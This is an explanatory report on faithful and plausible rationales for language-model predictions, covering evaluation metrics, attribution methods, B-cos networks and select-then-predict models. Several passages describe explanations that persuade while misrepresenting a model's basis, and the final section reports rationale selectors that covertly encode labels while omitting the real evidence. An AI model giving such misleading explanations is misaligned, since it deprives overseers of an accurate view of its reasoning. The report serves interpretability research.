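# Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Language Model Predictions, and Their Use in Ethical Deployment

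## Rationales, faithfulness and plausibility

A rationale is the part of a text, or a short written statement, that a model presents as the reason for its prediction about that text. If a model labels a film review as favourable and highlights the word "superb", the highlighted word is the rationale. Interest in rationales has grown because the most accurate language models are large neural networks, whose predictions come without reasons. Researchers judge a rationale by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what produced the prediction, and by its plausibility, meaning how convincing people find it. A rationale can have either property without the other, which complicates using rationales to decide whether a model is fit for use.

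### Why predictions come without reasons

A pretrained language model is a network that developers first train on large amounts of general text and then adapt to a particular task. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) described the standard early example, BERT, in the paper *BERT*. They took about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, picked 15 per cent of the word pieces at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to recover them from the words on either side. They also trained it to tell whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters (the numbers set during training) and the larger one has 340 million.

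A developer can easily turn this network into a classifier by adding one layer on top. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and after twelve layers of computation the smaller version has a list of 768 numbers for that marker, which serves as a summary of the whole text. The new layer multiplies these numbers by a set of weights for each possible label to give one score per label, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a choice between "favourable" and "unfavourable", the layer needs only 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. The developer then fine-tunes the network by training it on labelled reviews, which adjusts the new weights and all the old ones together.

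The model outputs two numbers, say 0.90 for favourable and 0.10 for unfavourable. No step produces a reason, and the training examples contained only texts and labels. Anyone with the model can print every parameter and intermediate result, but there are a great many of them, and no single one corresponds to anything a person would call a reason. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) made the same criticism of the smaller networks of their day in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*. They gave medicine as the case where the problem matters most, because doctors who use a prediction to choose a treatment need to be able to check its basis.

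Newer and much larger models do many tasks from a written instruction, without fine-tuning for each task. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a separate way of using language models that calls for its own kinds of explanation. A user can ask such a model why it gave an answer and will get a fluent reply. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same text-producing process generates both the answer and the reply, and that this process has no access to a record of how the answer arose. The model's stated reason therefore also needs checking.

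### What counts as a rationale

Lei and colleagues gave "rationale" its usual meaning for neural networks. Their rationale is a subset of the input's words that must form short, coherent pieces of text and be enough alone for the model to make nearly the same prediction as it does from the full text. In their example, a reviewer gives a beer five stars for looks, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". It excludes the rest of the review, which is about aroma and carbonation.

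*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses "rationale" more loosely, for "snippets that support outputs". It collects seven datasets, including film reviews, factual claims and reports of medical trials, in which people have marked the passages that justify each label. These passages are rationales too, though no model helped choose them. A rationale should be sufficient for the label but need not be comprehensive, which would mean containing all the evidence. The paper's measurements also use this distinction. If a reviewer praises a film in five places, each is a sufficient rationale, and an annotator may well have stopped after marking two.

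So "rationale" can mean either the words that justify a label or the words that led a model to produce it, and these may not be the same. A person can mark the words that justify a label without using a model, but finding the words that led to a model's prediction requires examining the model.

A rationale can also be free text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, covers highlighted input words, written explanations, and the step-by-step reasoning that large models write before they answer. Free text can include information that was not in the input. This often makes the rationale easier to follow, but it also makes it harder to test, because information that is not in the input cannot be deleted from it.

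### Two independent properties

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the reader. The definitions in general use come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. ("Reasoning" here means whatever computation led to the prediction.) *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a recent survey, keeps both terms and notes that an explanation can therefore be plausible to its audience even if it is incorrect or does not match the model.

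"Faithfulness" has a second sense in the literature. Researchers who study hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce false or unsupported statements, call an output faithful when it stays true to the user's input. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse the two senses. In this report, "faithful" always means true to the model.

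An invented example shows that faithfulness and plausibility are independent. Two classifiers both label the review "Saw it on Friday. The acting is superb." as favourable. Classifier A relies on "superb". Classifier B relies on "Friday", because favourable reviews in its training data happened to mention Fridays more often.

| Classifier relies on | Rationale shown | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
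| "superb" (A) | "superb" | yes | yes |
| "Friday" (B) | "Friday" | yes | no |
| "Friday" (B) | "superb" | no | yes |
| "superb" (A) | "Friday" | no | no |

The rationale "Friday" for classifier B will look absurd to any reader, but it is the most useful line in the table because the developer can see from it that the classifier has learned to rely on an irrelevant word. Giving "superb" as B's rationale would reassure readers and hide this fault. Both classifiers happen to be right about this review, but Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a wrong prediction can also have a faithful explanation. If B labels a hostile review favourable because it mentions Friday, "Friday" is a faithful explanation of the mistake.

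The combination in the third row is easy to produce without any intent to deceive. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that attach a separate text generator to a model and train the generator on explanations written by people. The generator learns to write what a person would write, so its output will tend to be plausible, but nothing in the training requires that output to reflect how the model made its prediction.

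Jacovi and Goldberg use a courtroom example to argue for keeping the two properties apart. A judge receives a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Because that belief has legal consequences, they argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. To illustrate with invented details, suppose the score rests mainly on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation lists earlier convictions. A judge given no explanation would at least know that the basis of the score is unknown, and a judge told about the postcode could object to it. A judge told about the convictions would see an ordinary legal reason and have no cause to look further.

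This is a thought experiment with no data on judges behind it, and experiments would be needed to show whether people do worse with such an explanation than with none. The worry arose with earlier models, but Herrewijnen and colleagues raise much the same one about large language models, which produce fluent text easily, in high-stakes settings. They cite recent studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

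An explanation can help people do their work without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a second hypothetical system, which highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model relied on. Helpfulness, which Sun calls utility, is therefore a third property, and good results from users don't show that an explanation is faithful. This system would still be useful to a person who only needs to know when to trust an answer, though not to someone looking for bias.

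It also follows that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who already knew how the model reached its prediction wouldn't need the explanation. A reader's approval measures plausibility instead. They rule out correct labels as a standard for faithfulness for the same reason. Labels record what a model should do, and an explanation has to work for the model's errors as well.

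Herman saw a slower danger in relying on human approval. If researchers rank explanation methods by how much people like them or how well people use them, the top-ranked methods get published and later researchers copy them. Over several rounds, the field drifts towards whatever suits human expectations, although nobody decided to trade accuracy for appeal. Herman suggested working in two stages instead. Researchers would first build the most accurate explanation that the format permits, such as a decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions) forty levels deep, and then cut it to ten levels so that a person can read it. The cut still reduces accuracy, but it is an explicit step, so researchers can measure the loss.

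An explanation is simpler than the model it explains, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find some input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for answering questions, or reliable on one group of inputs but not on another.

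### Putting numbers on them

DeYoung and colleagues proposed measures for both properties. For faithfulness they compare the model's output on altered versions of the text. Write x for the full text, r for the rationale, and p(·) for the probability that the model gives to the label it originally predicted. Then:

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed. A large fall suggests that the removed words mattered, so higher is better. A negative value means that the probability rose instead. Sufficiency is the fall when only the rationale is kept. Here lower is better, which confuses many readers because the name suggests that a sufficient rationale would score high.

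For plausibility a common measure is token F1, which compares the machine's words with those that people marked. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) Precision is the share of the machine's words that people also marked, and recall is the share of the people's words that the machine found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The review about Friday can serve as a worked example, again with invented numbers. Classifier A gives it a 0.90 probability of being favourable. The machine's rationale is "superb". Removing that word lowers the probability to 0.35, and keeping only that word gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, both good scores. People marked "acting" and "superb". Precision is 1 because the only word in the machine's rationale is among theirs, and recall is 0.5 because the rationale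 includes one of their two words. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67.

The same rationale could also be given for classifier B, which relies on "Friday". If B also gives 0.90 on the full text, but 0.88 without "superb" and 0.55 on "superb" alone, comprehensiveness falls to 0.02 and sufficiency worsens to 0.35. F1 is still 0.67 because its formula contains no term for the model. A high F1 shows that a rationale resembles what people would choose, and DeYoung and colleagues explicitly say that such agreement doesn't establish that the model relied on those words.

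Many methods score every word instead of selecting a few. To apply the two faithfulness formulas to these methods, DeYoung and colleagues either keep the top-scoring words, up to the average length of a human rationale in that dataset, or average the result over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent. They measure agreement with people by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all possible cut-offs.

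Their own results show that, in real models, the method that does best on one property may not do best on the other. They scored the words in film reviews in several ways for the same classifier. Attention weights, which the network computes as it combines information from different words, reached 0.417 on agreement with human marks and 0.129 on comprehensiveness. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text, was lower on agreement, at 0.280, but higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187. Random scores got 0.259 and 0.058. Of the seven datasets tested, attention had the best agreement on five, and LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six.

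These are baseline models from 2019, and the comparison is only as reliable as the deletion measure it uses. However, more recent work points to the same conclusion. Sun tested explanations made of linked pairs of phrases, such as a phrase in a claim and its counterpart in the evidence. These explanations did best on most of the properties measured, but still showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotation.

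DeYoung and colleagues did not claim that their formulas were the best available, and they called the measurement of faithfulness an open question. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still describes the formulas as widely adopted. Sun treats them as the common tests for highlighted words, but warns that deleting words can leave a text unlike those the model normally handles.

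### Three claims about ethical use

Researchers usually give practical reasons for wanting rationales. Zhao and colleagues write that explanations let end users place appropriate trust in a model and help developers find unintended bias and other faults. Storek, Subbiah and McKeown (2023), in *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection*, also connect rationales to decisions about deployment. One part of their BERT-based model selects a rationale, and another predicts from it alone. During training, they mix random words into the rationale to make the selections more plausible.

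In the ethics statement at the end they write that they believe better rationales can help uncover and mitigate the learned bias of models such as BERT, along with mistakes in implementation. Rationales that are both plausible and faithful, they continue, increase transparency, which improves the end user's understanding of a prediction and allows practitioners to make "more informed ethical choices in deploying models". An end user here is a person who receives a prediction, acts on it or is affected by it. A practitioner is someone who builds, checks, releases or monitors the model. The statement contains three claims that evidence could support or undermine:

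1. Rationales uncover bias that a model has learned, and help people to reduce it.
2. Rationales improve end users' understanding of a model's predictions.
3. Rationales allow practitioners to make better-informed ethical choices about deployment.

The claims that rationales help developers find and remove bias, help people understand a model, and inform deployment decisions need different kinds of evidence. To test the claim about bias, experimenters need a model whose bias they know about from some other source. They can then check whether the rationales reveal the bias and whether acting on them makes the model fairer. Both checks are needed because a developer may find a bias and fail to remove it. Testing understanding requires experiments with people. Their ability to predict what the model will do next is better evidence than their reports that they understand it, because a persuasive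 but false rationale would produce the same reports. For deployment, the evidence would have to come from practitioners at work, showing whether a rationale changed a decision to release, restrict or withhold a model, and whether the new decision was better informed.

Requiring rationales to be both plausible and faithful is also hard to reconcile with the aim of finding bias. Storek and colleagues define a plausible rationale as one that can convince a human of the correct prediction. But when a prediction rests on a prejudice, a faithful rationale points to something that a fair-minded reader would reject as a reason, and the prediction may also be wrong, so the rationale may be implausible.

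Storek and colleagues assert the three claims without testing them, which is common in an ethics statement. They measured accuracy, overlap with human rationales, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and read 20 randomly chosen reviews to see how the added noise had changed the selections. None of this work involved a bias audit, an end user or a decision about deployment.

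## How word scores are computed for a prediction already made

An attribution method scores each input word by its contribution to a prediction that a trained model has already made. The common methods define contribution differently, so they can give the same word very different scores.

### Removing one word at a time

Occlusion, also known as leave-one-out, is the simplest method. The developer runs the model on the full text, removes one word, runs the model again, and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls:

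score of word i = p(x) − p(x without word i)

This is the comprehensiveness formula applied to a single word. Suppose a classifier gives the review "Thin plot, superb acting" a 0.80 probability of being favourable. With invented numbers, occlusion might produce these scores:

| Word removed | Probability of "favourable" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| thin | 0.93 | −0.13 |
| plot | 0.82 | −0.02 |
| superb | 0.25 | 0.55 |
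| acting | 0.76 | 0.04 |

"Superb" did most to produce the prediction. "Thin" has a negative score because the model became more confident without it.

Occlusion requires running the model once per word, plus once on the full text. It uses only the model's outputs, so an outsider can apply it to a model whose parameters are secret, as long as those outputs include probabilities.

The main weakness of occlusion, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that it treats words as independent of one another. Suppose a model scores the two-word review "Superb, moving" at 0.90 and would score either word alone at 0.88. Occlusion then gives each word a score of 0.02, as though neither mattered. Some models also stay confident when the remaining words are nonsense.

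### Following the gradient

Gradient methods measure the effect of a very small change to a word instead of its removal. This is possible because a language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before doing anything else with it. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of these numbers changes and the rest stay fixed:

gradient for number j = ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

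Here f(x) is the model's output for the predicted label. The software that trains neural networks already computes derivatives, so a single backward pass gives the gradients for every word. The developer needs access to the model's parameters.

A gradient shows how sensitive the output is to a number but ignores how large the number is. Input times gradient multiplies the two:

score for number j = xⱼ × ∂f(x)/∂xⱼ

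If the model were f(x) = 3x and x were 2, the score would be 2 × 3 = 6, which is the whole output. Neural networks are rarely this simple. Suppose a function's output equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods give a score of zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. This problem, called saturation, can arise when a model is already very confident. Zhao and colleagues add that shifting all the inputs by a constant can change gradient scores without changing the prediction.

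Integrated gradients deals with the flat region by measuring the gradient at many points. The developer picks a neutral starting input x′, called the baseline, such as a text made up of padding markers. The method moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the input:

score for number j = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

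In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), the output for the real text minus the output for the baseline.

Every score is therefore relative to the baseline, and Zhao and colleagues report that there are no clear criteria for choosing one. The straight path between two embeddings also passes through points that correspond to no word. Several variants are designed to fit the path to language better, but they all need many gradient calculations, while the simpler methods need one.

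### Turning a list of numbers into one score

Because gradient methods score each number in an embedding, they produce 768 scores per word for the smaller BERT, and the developer has to combine these into one. The two usual ways are the average and the L2 norm:

average = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_d) / d

L2 norm = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_d²)

If embeddings had only four numbers, one word might have the scores 0.6, −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, and another might have 0.1 four times. The averages are −0.025 and 0.1, so the second word appears to matter more and the first appears to count slightly against the prediction. The L2 norms are 0.84 and 0.2, which makes the first word much more important.

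Averaging the scores keeps the direction of a word's contribution, but positive and negative scores cancel out. Summing them gives the same ranking. The L2 norm squares the scores, which removes their signs, so it measures how strongly a word affected the output but not which label it favoured. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used sums in its main experiments because they did better than the L2 norm on its tests of faithfulness. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model reacts to the word "Muslim" at all may be better served by a reliable measure of size than by an unreliable measure of direction.

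### Removing many words at once

LIME and Shapley-value methods remove words in combination, and like occlusion they need only the model's outputs. LIME makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the model's probability for each copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if the copy contains that word and 0 if it doesn't. LIME finds the weights w that minimize the total of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]², where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original text. Each word's weight is its score. Wang, Rao and colleagues used 3,000 copies for each text.

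This method assumes that the model behaves roughly like a weighted sum for texts close to the original. If it doesn't, the weights describe the formula better than they describe the model. Because the copies are generated randomly, two runs can give different scores. The scores also need not add up to the model's output.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Starting from an empty text, the method adds the words one at a time and notes how much the output rises when each word joins. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over all possible orders:

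φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(earlier words and word i) − v(earlier words)]

The sum runs over all n! orders of the n words, and v is the model's output for a set of words. In the "Superb, moving" example, suppose the model gives 0.50 to an empty text. Whichever word comes first raises the probability by 0.38, to 0.88, and the second adds 0.02. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets the average of the two gains, 0.20. The two scores add up to the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90, which occlusion almost entirely missed.

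Shapley values are hard to compute exactly because even a 20-word text has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible subsets of words, so practical methods estimate them. Shapley value sampling uses a limited number of random orders, while KernelSHAP fits a formula like LIME's, with weights chosen so that the results approximate Shapley values. Both methods still need a way to represent absent words, and Zhao and colleagues say the right choice is as unclear here as it is for integrated gradients.

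### Attention weights and the argument over them

Attention weights require no extra calculation, because the network produces them while making its prediction. At each layer, the network updates its representation of a word by mixing in information from the other words. The weight that word i gives to word j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

The lists q and k are computed from the words' current representations, d is their length, and the division makes each word's weights add up to one. The smaller BERT computes these weights 12 times in parallel at each of its 12 layers, which gives 144 sets for one text. The developer has to pick some or average them. The weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against a prediction. They are also the same whichever label the developer is asking about.

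These attention weights may not show how important each word was to the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradient and leave-one-out scores and found only weak agreement. They also shuffled the weights and searched for sets of weights as different as possible from the originals, and in many cases the predictions hardly changed. They argued that if two quite different sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to call either one the explanation.

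Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the search treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them, so it might find weights that the trained network would never produce. A fairer test trains a complete second network to make similar predictions with different attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used that approach and found such networks for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The original criticism therefore seems to hold better for some tasks than for others, but it gives developers a good reason to check attention weights before treating them as an explanation.

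### What the methods cost

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, timed most of these methods on BERT and on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about 4 billion parameters. They explained 200 online comments one at a time on H100 graphics processors. The figures are averages per comment:

| Method | BERT, seconds | BERT, memory (GB) | Qwen3-4B, seconds | Qwen3-4B, memory (GB) |
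|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.027 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 16.6 |
| Gradient | 0.026 | 0.6 | 0.237 | 19.6 |
| Input times gradient | 0.025 | 0.6 | 0.236 | 19.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 7.0 | 1.784 | 101.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.138 | 0.5 | 1.374 | 20.0 |
| Occlusion | 0.330 | 0.5 | 4.204 | 15.6 |

On BERT, every method takes a fraction of a second. On the larger model, occlusion takes more than four seconds per comment, and integrated gradients needs more memory than one 80-gigabyte processor has. Neither is a serious obstacle to auditing a few hundred predictions, but both would matter to a company explaining every prediction of a busy service.

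Computing time rises sharply with longer texts and more samples. In tests by Wang, Rao and colleagues on film reviews, which are much longer than most comments, LIME took 6.8 seconds per review on BERT and Shapley value sampling took 37 seconds.

### Different methods, different answers

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often attribution methods disagree about the same prediction. Of the 25 data scientists they first interviewed, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. Because the methods use different scales, the interviewees compared the top features, their order and their signs rather than the raw scores.

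The researchers turned these habits into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k words that two methods have in common, and rank agreement counts only the common words that are also in the same position. In the review "Thin plot, superb acting", occlusion ranks "superb", "thin" and "acting" highest, in that order, by the magnitude of their scores. If another method's top three were "superb", "acting" and "plot", in that order, feature agreement would be 2/3 and rank agreement 1/3.

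For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a classifier to sort news into four topics and compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. For the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Feature agreement was higher for related methods, reaching 0.61 for gradient and input times gradient. The correlation between complete rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and the other methods, and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP and the others.

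Rank agreement is a strict measure, because one extra word at the top of a list moves every other word out of position. The correlations suggest partial agreement, which is still a problem for anyone who reads only the first few words. The news classifier was an LSTM, an older kind of network, so the exact figures may not apply to BERT. However, on tabular data about defendants and borrowers, the same study found that disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a simple statistical model, so there is little reason to expect more agreement with a larger network.

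Two methods can correctly compute different scores for the same word. In "Superb, moving", each word scored 0.02 under occlusion and had a Shapley value of 0.20. Occlusion measures how much the prediction changes when one word is removed, while Shapley values divide the credit for the whole prediction among the words. A developer who knows which of these matters can choose between them, but an end user who sees only highlighted words can't tell which one the highlighting shows.

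*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different explanation methods agree more, with a setting that controls how much. Greater agreement would spare practitioners some confusion, but it wouldn't guarantee faithfulness, since two methods can give the same misleading answer.

### Building the scores into the network

All of these methods try to explain networks that were not designed to be explainable. Wang, Rao and colleagues instead alter the network so that its own calculation produces the word scores. They adapted the design, called B-cos, from earlier work on images.

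For any single input, the calculation in a network like BERT can be written approximately as:

f(x) = W(x)x + b(x)

W(x) is a set of weights that multiply the input, and b(x) is an offset that comes from the "bias terms", which are fixed numbers the network adds at each layer and are unrelated to social bias. Both W(x) and b(x) depend on the input. Using each word's part of W(x)x as its score has two problems. It leaves out b(x), which belongs to no word, and in ordinary networks W(x) often gives weight to irrelevant words.

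B-cos models remove the bias terms, so there is nothing left over. They also replace each ordinary multiplication of an input x by a list of weights w with:

ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is w scaled to length one, and the cosine measures how closely x and ŵ point in the same direction. With B = 1.5, a cosine of 0.9 multiplies the result by 0.95 and a cosine of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.32, so weak matches shrink much more than strong ones. To predict confidently, the network has to learn weights that closely match useful patterns in the text, and irrelevant words should end up with low scores.

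The method starts with a pretrained model such as BERT, makes these changes, and fine-tunes it on the task as usual. When the model makes a prediction, its layers combine into a single W(x), and the word scores add up exactly to the model's output before it is converted into a probability. This doesn't fully settle whether the scores are faithful, because W(x) depends on every word in the text. Removing one word changes the weights on all the others, so a word's score is not a prediction of how the output would change without that word.

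Wang, Rao and colleagues compared B-cos BERT with six attribution methods on ordinary BERT, using three datasets: news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). Besides comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they used a pointing test. They joined two texts with different labels, asked for an explanation of each label, and measured how much of the positive score fell on the right text. Attention gets 50 per cent by design, because it gives the same weights for both labels. The table shows the results in percentage points, with the best of the six methods chosen separately for each figure:

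| Measure | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, best other method | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
| Comprehensiveness, B-cos | 64.2 | 74.2 | 59.7 |
| Sufficiency, best other method | 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Sufficiency, B-cos | −1.3 | −2.9 | −4.9 |
| Pointing test, best other method | 84.5 | 71.3 | 67.2 |
| Pointing test, B-cos | 87.9 | 70.4 | 77.6 |

B-cos did better on everything except the pointing test for film reviews, where Shapley value sampling scored slightly higher. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, another method also scored higher than B-cos on the pointing test for news topics, by 90.4 to 86.6.

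Part of the gain in comprehensiveness probably comes from the altered model rather than from better explanations of it. On HateXplain, input times gradient scored 19.2 on ordinary BERT and 44.9 on B-cos BERT. The B-cos scores reached 59.7 on the same altered model, so they do have an advantage over input times gradient, but the comparison with ordinary BERT overstates it. Researchers also dispute how well deletion tests rank explanations.

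In a human study, five annotators rated explanations of 100 short texts from 1 to 5 on how easy they were to understand and how well they matched the reasoning a person would use. B-cos scored significantly higher than three other methods on both. These ratings measure plausibility, and the study didn't test whether the annotators could predict the model's behaviour any better.

The changes reduced accuracy by 3.1 points on film reviews and from 80.8 to 78.6 per cent on HateXplain, although the paper's text describes the latter loss as about 1 per cent. But explaining a film review took only 0.08 seconds. The researchers also converted two models that generate text, GPT-2 small and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, but this required further training on 500,000 and 4 million sentences respectively. Someone without access to a model's parameters couldn't convert it.

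The altered models also relied more on some misleading cues. People had labelled 49 per cent of the HateXplain test posts containing the word "black" as toxic. Ordinary BERT labelled 53 per cent of these posts as toxic, B-cos BERT with B = 1.5 labelled 57 per cent, and a version with B = 2.5 labelled 74 per cent. Wang, Rao and colleagues suggest that clearer explanations make such faults easier to detect and correct, but left that for future work. They recommend a lower value of B where the training data may be biased.

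## Models that must predict from their own rationale

A select-then-predict model has two networks. The selector reads the full text and picks some of its words as the rationale, and the predictor produces the label from those words alone. Attribution methods and B-cos models, by contrast, explain predictions that may depend on any word in the text.

### Training the two parts together

Lei and colleagues introduced this design for text. Their selector gives each word a probability of being kept, then draws a mask, a list with a 1 for each word it keeps and a 0 for each word it drops. For the review "Thin plot, superb acting", the mask 0, 0, 1, 1 passes "superb acting" to the predictor.

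The training examples contain texts and ratings but no marked rationales, so the selector has to learn which words to pick from how well the predictor does with them. Training adjusts both networks to reduce a joint cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words kept) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a change from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, between neighbouring words. The mask above keeps two words and has one switch. The mask 1, 0, 1, 0, which keeps "thin" and "superb", also keeps two words but has three switches, so its penalty is larger. The developer sets λ₁ and λ₂ to control how short and how continuous the rationales are. Without the penalty on length, the selector could keep the whole review.

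The on-or-off choice complicates training. Networks normally learn by following gradients, but a word is either in the rationale or out of it, and there is nothing in between for a gradient to measure. Lei and colleagues draw a few masks at random, calculate the cost of each, and use them to estimate a gradient for the selector's parameters θ:

gradient ≈ average of cost(mask) × ∂ log p(mask)/∂θ

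Adjusting θ against this gradient makes masks with high loss less likely and masks with low loss more likely. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, count sampled gradient estimates among the design's main faults because they make training slow and unstable. Some later models avoid sampling by using a smooth approximation of the mask, as *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes.

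Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews that rate several aspects of each beer. To explain the rating for appearance, the selector picked about 14 per cent of the words, and 96.3 per cent of these came from sentences that people had labelled as about appearance. An attention model scored 80.6 per cent. But this test is fairly easy. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* that reviews often devote one sentence to each aspect, so a selector can do well just by finding the right topic.

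### What the restriction guarantees

By design, the predictor receives only the words that the selector chose as the rationale. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how people might use this. A developer could separate errors where the selector chose the wrong words from errors where the predictor drew the wrong conclusion from the right words. A person disputing a decision could point to a relevant passage that the model left out of the rationale.

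The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole text. Any word can influence which words the selector picks, and the rationale doesn't show why it picked them.

Jacovi and Goldberg show why this matters with an invented review, whose writer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. Suppose developers trained the selector to imitate human-marked rationales, and "Iran" goes with negative labels more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector can then respond to "Iran" by picking "disappointed", and the predictor will label the review negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, even though the rationale contains neither word.

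The rationale in this example correctly records what the predictor received, and a developer checking it for prejudice would find nothing wrong. The example is hypothetical, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the design's guarantee isn't enough to support the claim that rationales uncover bias. To detect the prejudice, the developer would have to swap the country's name and rerun the model, which doesn't require a rationale.

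### How training can produce meaningless rationales

The joint training objective rewards any short selection that helps the predictor reach the right label, whether or not a person could see the connection. Storek and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong.

A misleading correlation in the data can affect which words a selector picks. In the beer data, the ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5 per cent, so praise for a beer's taste helps to predict its appearance rating. A selector may therefore pick "delicious" as the rationale for a high appearance rating. This rationale is implausible but could be faithful, and it could help a developer see that the model has mixed up the two aspects.

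Bias from pretraining can have a similar effect. Suppose the selector and the predictor both start as copies of BERT, and BERT already associates a country's name with bad news. The name can then serve as a rationale for a negative label even if nothing in the task's training data supports the connection.

The selector can also classify the text itself and encode the label in its choice of words, which the predictor learns to decode. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor achieves perfect accuracy by detecting which position the word came from, and the rationale is as short as possible, but the word doesn't explain the label. Selecting a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones would work just as well.

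Yu and colleagues found signs of this. When they trained Lei and colleagues' model on descriptions of how beers look, it tended to pick colour words such as "yellow". Most of the descriptions begin with a colour, so the selector could have used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The model's accuracy was 76.4 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for a model that read the full text. But colour is also part of a beer's appearance, so these rationales don't prove that the selector was signalling labels in this way.

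Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They gave the selector a label that an ordinary classifier had predicted from the full text. The predictor's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 87.0 per cent, almost the same as with the full text. But the accuracy of a separate classifier trained only on the words left out of the rationale also rose, from 74.6 to 85.8 per cent, so the selector was passing on the label while leaving out most of the real evidence.

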